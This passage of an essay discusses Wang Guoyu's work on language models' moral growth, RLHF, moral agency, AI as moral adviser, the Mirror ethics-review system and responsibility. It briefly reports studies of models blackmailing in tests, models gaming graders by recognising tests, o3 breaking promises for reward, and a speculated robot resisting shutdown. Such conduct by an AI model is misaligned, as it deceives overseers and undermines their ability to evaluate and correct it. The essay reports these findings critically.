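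The experiments suggest that including reasons in training examples matters. When the researchers trained a model on examples of good responses, its rate of blackmail in one test fell from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of an AI advising users who faced ethical dilemmas, then tested it in situations where it faced a dilemma itself. They found that 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice helped as much as 85 million tokens of material that closely imitated the test.

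This looks more like Dewey's character than a simple habit does, because what the model learned in one role affected what it did in another. It also qualifies the 2025 paper's pessimism. The models in these experiments learned from written examples that included reasons, so RLHF alone may still be limited, but the results are evidence against any stronger claim that training can't take a model beyond separate habits.

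Even so, a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't show whether a model has grown morally, because a model that recognises a test may behave well to get the score. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that treated the conflict between a user and a grader as a trap and chose the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To find out whether a model has anything like character, researchers would need to see what it does when it believes nobody is grading it, and more capable models are harder to convince of that.

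### Can RLHF fully align a model with human values?

Wang and colleagues argue that the limits on a language model's moral growth also limit RLHF as a method of alignment, and they conclude that society needs external governance and legal regulation. This conclusion is sound, but it hardly depends on whether models are self-conscious, since even self-conscious adults of good character need courts and professional rules.

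The word "fully" is also a problem, because RLHF fits a model to the preferences of its raters, who may not want what is good for them and do not represent humanity. The 2025 paper cites Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which distinguishes the technical problem of getting values into a machine from the question of which values to choose. Delphi, a language model that researchers trained on collections of moral judgements, illustrates the difference. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* discusses work reporting that Delphi's principles matched liberal Western views and put personal autonomy above community and religious purity. More training of the same kind would have fitted Delphi more closely to those views, but many people in Shanghai or Cairo would not have considered it better aligned. The mirror argument of 2022 led to a similar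 point about training data, which also applies to feedback.

### Is the model a moral agent?

Wang and colleagues accept that newer models give better moral answers than earlier ones. But their conclusion implies that today's models are not moral agents in the way an adult is, because they lack both character and self-consciousness. Others who test models also distinguish good answers from moral agency. *TPvG* (2026), a framework for studying how models respond to moral decisions in sequence, says in its ethics statement that its results are not evidence of moral agency or emotional experience.

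Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set a much lower threshold in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They require an agent to be interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (it can change the rules it follows based on experience). Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, even if it has no consciousness, free will or emotions. They separate this kind of agency from responsibility, so people can correct a harmful program or shut it down without blaming it.

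A chatbot with fixed parameters that waits for each question has a doubtful claim to autonomy and adaptability, but an AI agent that works for hours, keeps notes and changes its plans has a better one. Floridi and Sanders add that the answer depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the features an observer chooses to consider. The same model looks more adaptable to someone who watches its whole training than to someone who sees one conversation. By Floridi and Sanders's standard, a lack of self-consciousness would not exclude a model from being a moral agent. Their disagreement with Wang and colleagues is partly about what "moral agent" means. Floridi and Sanders want to identify sources of moral good and harm, while the 2025 paper is about the kind of development that makes a person trustworthy. A model that breaks 87% of its promises could still be a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's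 less demanding sense, so calling it one would not tell us whether to rely on it.

Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) that a computer can meet most of the traditional conditions for moral agency but cannot form intentions to act that come from its own freedom. She held that a computer, unlike a rock, isn't morally neutral, because people made it for a purpose. In her view, when someone acts with a computer, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute to the action, and we should evaluate all three.

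Johnson's view fits Wang's earlier work on values in technology, and it fits RLHF up to a point, since raters and developers supply the purposes. It fits less well when training produces behaviour that nobody intended. The developers of o3 didn't want it to break promises for the sake of a score. Johnson could reply that they chose to train by reward and deployed or tested what came out, so they are still responsible for the behaviour. That seems right, but we can no longer predict much about what the machine will do from its designers' purposes. The idea of moral growth is useful because it directs attention to what a model has learned.

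Other Chinese work goes further than the 2025 paper. In *Knowledgeable Ignorance*, Wang Wei, who works at Fudan's School of Philosophy and is apparently the 2025 paper's second author, argues that large models don't really know anything, because they lack belief and can't justify what they produce. Aristotle held that ignorance excuses some wrongs but not others. Wang Wei applies this to models, excusing most of their ignorance but holding that they should bear moral responsibility for ignorance that is "non-robust". The term comes from engineering, where a robust system keeps working when its input changes slightly. It is hard to see, though, how a system with no beliefs could deserve blame. Luo and Li, in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as developing from a tool into a "quasi-subject". Neither view is Wang Guoyu's.

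### Moral patients and the "potential other"

The argument about character leaves open whether a model is a moral patient, since a newborn child has no character either and is still a moral patient. Even if Wang and colleagues are right about everything in their conclusion, a model might still have interests that count morally. Wang Guoyu has apparently published nothing on robot rights or on whether AI could be conscious in this broader sense, so the closest she comes to a position is her remark with her co-authors about self-consciousness.

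The topic is not new in China. In 2020, Yang Tongjin described how environmental ethics had separated moral patients from moral agents to include animals and the rest of nature, and how robot ethics was extending both categories to machines. What a model writes about itself is little help in deciding whether it can grow morally. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that RLHF makes a model's output seem more human, for example when it writes "I'm sorry", although current models have no emotional life behind the words. People reward answers that sound human, so a model would be likely to apologize whether or not it felt anything.

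Yang Qingfeng, by contrast, told Xinmin Weekly in March 2025 that people should stop seeing humanoid robots purely as tools and treat them as a "potential other". Yang said society should set basic principles for how far such robots may interact with people and to what extent they can have rights. Yang wants a robot's basic settings to be strictly aligned with human values, but also wants the robot to be free to evolve, with some room for learning without supervision.

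The word "other" recalls a wider debate, which Wang Xie (2026) recounts in *该不该给AI发身份证？* ("Should AI be given an identity card?"). The American philosopher David Gunkel argues that we can't verify consciousness from outside, so our treatment of robots should depend on how we relate to them. Vincent Müller objected in 2021 that a pencil would then gain moral status if somebody cherished it. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued that the debate distracts from people whom AI already harms, such as the badly paid workers who label its data. Yang's word "potential" partly avoids Müller's objection, because it implies that a robot might become something a pencil can't. But the word doesn't specify what would have to change for a potential other to become an actual one, and without knowing that, nobody could say how large its "room for rights" should be.

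Yang's position is more generous to machines than the 2025 paper's and in one respect riskier. In the same interview, Yang warned that a robot might come to fear being switched off, try to preserve itself and harm people out of resentment. A robot that learns without supervision would be harder to check for this, and the strict basic settings would have to survive whatever it learned later. Kutasov and colleagues found that some ethical training carries over to new situations, but they tested models whose training they controlled, not robots that keep learning in people's homes.

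## AI as moral adviser and ethics reviewer, and who stays responsible

A language model might help people grow morally, whether or not it can do so itself. On 19 December 2025, Wang lectured at UESTC's Advanced Institute of Humanities and Social Sciences (AI-HSS) on "moral enhancement", the philosophers' term for using technology to improve people's moral judgement or conduct. The host's short account, AI-HSS's *Professor Wang Guoyu Addresses the 22nd “Humanities × Technology” Thinkers’ Forum* (2025), lists Wang's positions and the objections she considered, but gives little of the reasoning that connects them.

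### Improving the person or only the behaviour

Wang compared biotechnology, virtual reality and AI as means of moral enhancement. Biotechnology, such as gene editing or nanomedicine, would work on the body, and critics object that it may infringe free will. Virtual reality would work through immersive experience, but Wang saw a risk of mind control and doubted that what people feel in a headset affects what they do afterwards. AI would help people make moral decisions, but they might lose the power to decide, and they often can't see how an algorithm reached its answer.

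In a 2026 paper, Wang, Zhou and Liu defend a careful version of the virtual reality route. Their central idea is agential moral enhancement, which means using technology to make someone a better moral agent. A drug that only stopped a violent man from hitting people would not meet this standard, because he would understand no better why hitting is wrong.

The paper builds on *Empathy training through virtual reality* (Zahiu, Mihailov and Earp, 2023), which proposed virtual experiences that let people engage critically with moral insights without bypassing their capacity to reason. Zhou, Liu and Wang agree that taking another person's perspective can widen empathy, but they think empathy may not last and is not enough. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator can feel for both and still not know what to do. They argue that to become morally better, people have to refine their moral beliefs,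 deliberate better and develop their character. They therefore propose simulating what Dewey called problematic situations, where habit fails.

They would allow this only under professional supervision and with safeguards, which partly answers the worry about mind control. The worry about real actions is harder to answer by argument, because someone would have to observe whether the participants behave differently once they are back at work.

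### Deciding, advising and questioning

Within the AI route, Wang distinguished systems that decide in a person's place, systems that give moral advice, and systems that question the person as Socrates did. In a Chinese paper on AI moral enhancement, Huang Ge (2022) had already made a similar division into machines that decide, artificial advisers, and systems that assist people within a continuing relationship.

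A medical case, not one of Wang's, shows how much the roles differ. A man needs a kidney, and tests show that his younger brother could donate one. The brother privately tells the doctor that he doesn't want to, and asks her to tell the family that he isn't a suitable donor. She would mislead the family by agreeing, but if she refuses, the brother may give in to their pressure.

A system that decides for the doctor reads the file and sends the family a message, and she has judged only that the system is good enough to use. An advisory system might recommend telling the family only that the brother "is not a suitable donor", because confidentiality protects him and an unwilling donor is, in a sense, unsuitable. She can reject this advice, but she has to notice that the sentence is true only if "suitable" includes being willing, which the family won't think of. A Socratic system asks what she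 would say if the mother asked directly whether the tests had matched, or whether she would do the same for a brother who refused out of spite. She has to work out the answers herself, and may manage the next such case without help.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, defends the Socratic role, arguing that AI could improve people morally more effectively than human teaching only if it strengthened their ability to decide for themselves. The proposed assistant would be neutral, but neutrality is difficult even for a system that only asks questions. If it always begins by asking about the sick man's chances of survival, the doctor will probably think more about him than about his brother.

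Advice also leaves people less free to judge for themselves than it appears to. In the experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants considered whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Some received advice with an argument and others received advice without one. Both kinds changed participants' judgements, and people who are swayed by advice without an argument are not simply weighing reasons.

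Wang concluded that AI should help people make better decisions without replacing or controlling them, and that people must keep the final decision. This rules out the system that decides for the doctor, but it requires less than agential enhancement does. A doctor who accepts every recommendation still makes the final decision, and her judgement may get worse from lack of use.

### How Mirror reviews a research project

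Wang has also helped build an AI system for ethics review, in which a committee examines a research project for ethical problems before and during the work. In China, ethics review has spread from medicine to all scientific research, and the number of cases has risen sharply, according to Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025). Many institutions are not ready. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, which includes a survey of physicians in China, reports that 37.5% of hospitals have no standard procedures for AI ethics review.

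Wang's institute worked with Fudan computer scientists and other partners to develop Mirror, an AI system that assists such committees, and presented it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The paper *Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. Wang and the computer scientist Xingjun Ma are its two corresponding authors. The system is built around a small language model with 8 billion parameters, which the team trained on about 41,000 questions and answers from books, papers, regulations and expert statements on ethics.

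For low-risk studies, Mirror compares a project's application documents with a set of rules. The team turned laws and guidelines into rules with four parts: a condition, a responsible party, a word such as "must", and an action. A rule might be that if a study enrols children (condition), the investigator (party) must obtain a guardian's consent (action). Mirror identifies the type of research and the parties involved, then checks every rule that could apply, because Ding and colleagues consider a missed obligation worse than an unnecessary check. For each rule, it retrieves twenty passages from the documents, keeps the five most informative, and judges whether the project complies. Its report contains a summary of the main risks and an appendix with a verdict, a reason and the supporting passages for every rule.

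For riskier studies, AI agents play the full committee that Chinese regulations require: experts in ethics, law, medicine, life sciences and the relevant field, and a representative of society from outside the institution. Each examines the project under ten headings, including consent, data protection and justice. The agents then discuss their concerns with another agent that plays the project's lead researcher, and an agent acting as secretary writes up the unresolved issues and any disagreements.

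### What the tests show

Ding and colleagues tested the low-risk procedure on 100 real, anonymized applications in which experts had marked the violated rules. Recall is the share of real violations that a system found, and precision is the share of its reported violations that were real.

| Model | Help from Mirror's rules and retrieved passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 15% | 22% |
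| GPT-4.1 | yes | 63% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 18% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | 46% | 85% |
| Mirror's own model | yes | 94% | 76% |

At these rates, for every 100 real violations, Mirror would find 94 and wrongly report about 29 others. Much of the benefit comes from the rules and the retrieved passages, which also quadrupled GPT-4.1's recall.

Mirror's model answered 76% of general questions about research ethics correctly, ahead of GPT-4.1 but behind the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 83%. On questions about regulation, Mirror's model scored 66% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 82%. When Mirror's model reasoned step by step, its score on the general questions fell to 69%. Ding and colleagues suspect this happened because the reasoning examples in its training didn't match the way the underlying model already reasoned. Doubao, the AI model the team used to write the training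 questions, also marked the open-ended answers, so the marking may have favoured answers in its own style. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are now old, so a current general model given the same rules might well do better than Mirror's.

The evidence for the simulated committee is thinner. Experts invented ten difficult proposals and compared the systems' responses without scoring them, and the paper describes two of the cases. In one, a study of a hereditary disease, Mirror's response included a useful warning that genetic tests might reveal that a man was not a child's biological father. The responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did not include this warning. But the simulated review left the issue unresolved because the simulated researcher had no plan for it, and a real researcher might have had one.

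Using an agent to simulate the representative of society is a more serious problem. Committees include outsiders because the institution's own experts may not know how a study looks to the people it affects. A model trained on ethics texts can generate guesses about this, but it has no standing to represent those people. The agent could not take the outsider's place at the highest of Wang's three levels of governance, where the process of governing must be justified.

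### What changed in version 2.0

Fudan launched version 2.0 of Mirror on 17 July 2026. According to Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026), the system's scope grew from basic research to six areas: life sciences, biomedicine, medical devices, organ transplants, journal publications and medical AI. So far, the team has calibrated the rules only for basic research and medical AI, and is still developing the others. Mirror can now also answer questions during a review and check whether an application is complete. Institutions can adapt the rules and run the system on their own computers, which helps protect confidential files. Fudan and a national pilot base for medical AI, led by the university's Zhongshan Hospital, are trying it out.

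The developers also trained the new version with reinforcement learning from expert feedback, so that it follows experts' priorities and professional language. This should make the reports easier to use, but it may also teach the system to overlook whatever those experts overlook, much as the mirror argument of 2022 implies. Fudan's announcement includes no test results, so the published figures don't show whether version 2.0 is more accurate.

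### Does the committee still decide?

Fudan describes Mirror as assisting ethics committees "rather than replacing" them. The committee still has to decide which of Mirror's findings to accept, what changes to demand and whether the research may go ahead. This formally satisfies Wang's rule, but whether it does so in practice depends on how far the members defer to Mirror's report.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with access to an AI system's estimates. They did better overall with the AI, but its wrong advice led them to abandon correct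 judgements at a rate of about 7%.

Researchers often measure such influence as the "weight of advice":

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight of the AI's estimate is 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, while professional experience reduced it.

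Other studies found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammogram study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Training may not be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers containing deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult correct answers.

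A trial in ordinary practice was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from notes by those who didn't, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot. But the trial didn't plant errors, so it shows less about what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

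None of these studies tested ethics committees. Scientific peer review is closer to the work of these committees, and the question is also open there. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls for studies of whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on, and warns that reviewers' opinions could become more alike even when people stay involved.

Mirror quotes a passage when it reports a violation, so a committee member can check the finding and disagree. This doesn't help her catch violations that Mirror misses, and a long report of other findings may convince her that the review was thorough. A committee could guard against this by having members write down their own concerns before they open the report, and by occasionally slipping in an application with a known fault. It would also have to give members enough time. Rosbach's experts relied on the AI most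 under time pressure, and a committee that buys Mirror to clear twice as many cases creates the same pressure.

Deferring more to an AI that is usually right should mean fewer mistakes, and the pathologists did improve with AI. Wang's rule therefore needs a justification beyond accuracy. Somebody should be able to defend the decision to the people it affects, and a member who has merely signed Mirror's report can't do that.

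### Who answers for a mistake

We usually blame people only for what they could foresee and control. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because neither the maker nor the user can fully predict what the machines will do. When such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

Wang's rule that a person always makes the final decision seems to close the responsibility gap, but it can place a heavy burden on that person. Medicine, where Wang has also written with Qu and Chen about patient-centred AI, provides an example. In the interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients insisted on a responsible human. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. The physicians accepted this, but pointed out that they would have to answer for tools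 they had not designed and could not control. One wanted developers to share the responsibility, but thought it unlikely.

Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, suggests that talk of responsibility gaps reveals more about health professionals' existing obligations than about AI. This helps to separate two meanings of "responsibility". A doctor may owe her patient an explanation whatever tool she used, but it doesn't follow that she deserves the blame or should pay compensation for the harm.

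Blaming the adviser may not protect her either. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held people who acted selfishly on an AI's advice more responsible than those who did so on a person's advice, though they punished both equally. An honest mistake is different from selfishness, but the result gives committee members little reason to expect that "the system recommended it" will excuse them.

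Wang extends responsibility beyond the user. In the discussion after her lecture, she said that algorithms should be regulated and that companies must meet their ethical responsibilities. She also recommended value-sensitive design for resolving ethical conflicts. On this view, people rather than machines are responsible at every stage.

### Could the model itself be to blame?

Wang Wei, a doctoral student in the same department when he published *Knowledgeable Ignorance* in 2024, would hold models responsible for some of their ignorance. He sets aside the dispute over whether machines can be moral agents and reasons from human cases. In his examples, a father gives a child with Covid every cold medicine in the house, and the child's liver fails. One father had no idea the mixture was dangerous, and we tend to excuse him. Another had received an official warning but hadn't bothered to read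 it, so we blame him. A third read the warning and gave the medicines anyway, and we blame him more.

Wang Wei then applies these differences to language models. If a model can't have beliefs or justify them, its ignorance is "innate", like that of a hard disk full of books, and it can't be responsible for anything. He doesn't decide whether this is true of today's models. If a model can have knowledge, then like the first father, it is still not to blame for its ignorance of facts missing from its training data. But it is responsible for non-robust ignorance, rather like the second father, and for harm it causes knowingly, such as planning a bank robbery for a user although it knows robbery is wrong. He leaves open whether a model's responsibility would be moral or more like a knife's "responsibility" to cut well.

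Suppose that Mirror overlooks a missing consent form. If its rules don't mention the form, Wang Wei's scheme excuses it. If it usually notices such an omission but fails when a researcher words the application differently, its ignorance is non-robust. The distinction is useful to engineers even if no machine deserves blame, because they would fix the first failure by adding a rule and the second by making the model read applications more reliably. Even when the model is excused, its makers may have been careless in leaving out the rule, and Wang Wei says that developers remain responsible.

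Neither he nor Wang Guoyu explains how to divide the blame among several people. Suppose that Mirror misses a danger in a drug trial, the committee approves the trial and a participant is injured. Ding and colleagues warn that their test cases were mostly standard life-science studies and didn't cover the full range of high-risk clinical trials, so a hospital that relied on Mirror here would have ignored a published warning. The hospital would bear more of the blame if it had also given members only ten minutes for each application, while the member who signed would bear more if she had had all afternoon and never opened the file. Institutions can now change Mirror's rules, so the hospital might also have removed the rule that would have caught the danger.

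Wang's principles assign duties to the developer, the hospital and the doctor, but they don't settle who compensates the participant when all three have failed. With Mirror, it is hard even to identify the developer. Zhongshan Hospital helped to calibrate the rules and is also trying out the system. Wang leads one of the teams that built it, and also wants companies to answer for what they build.
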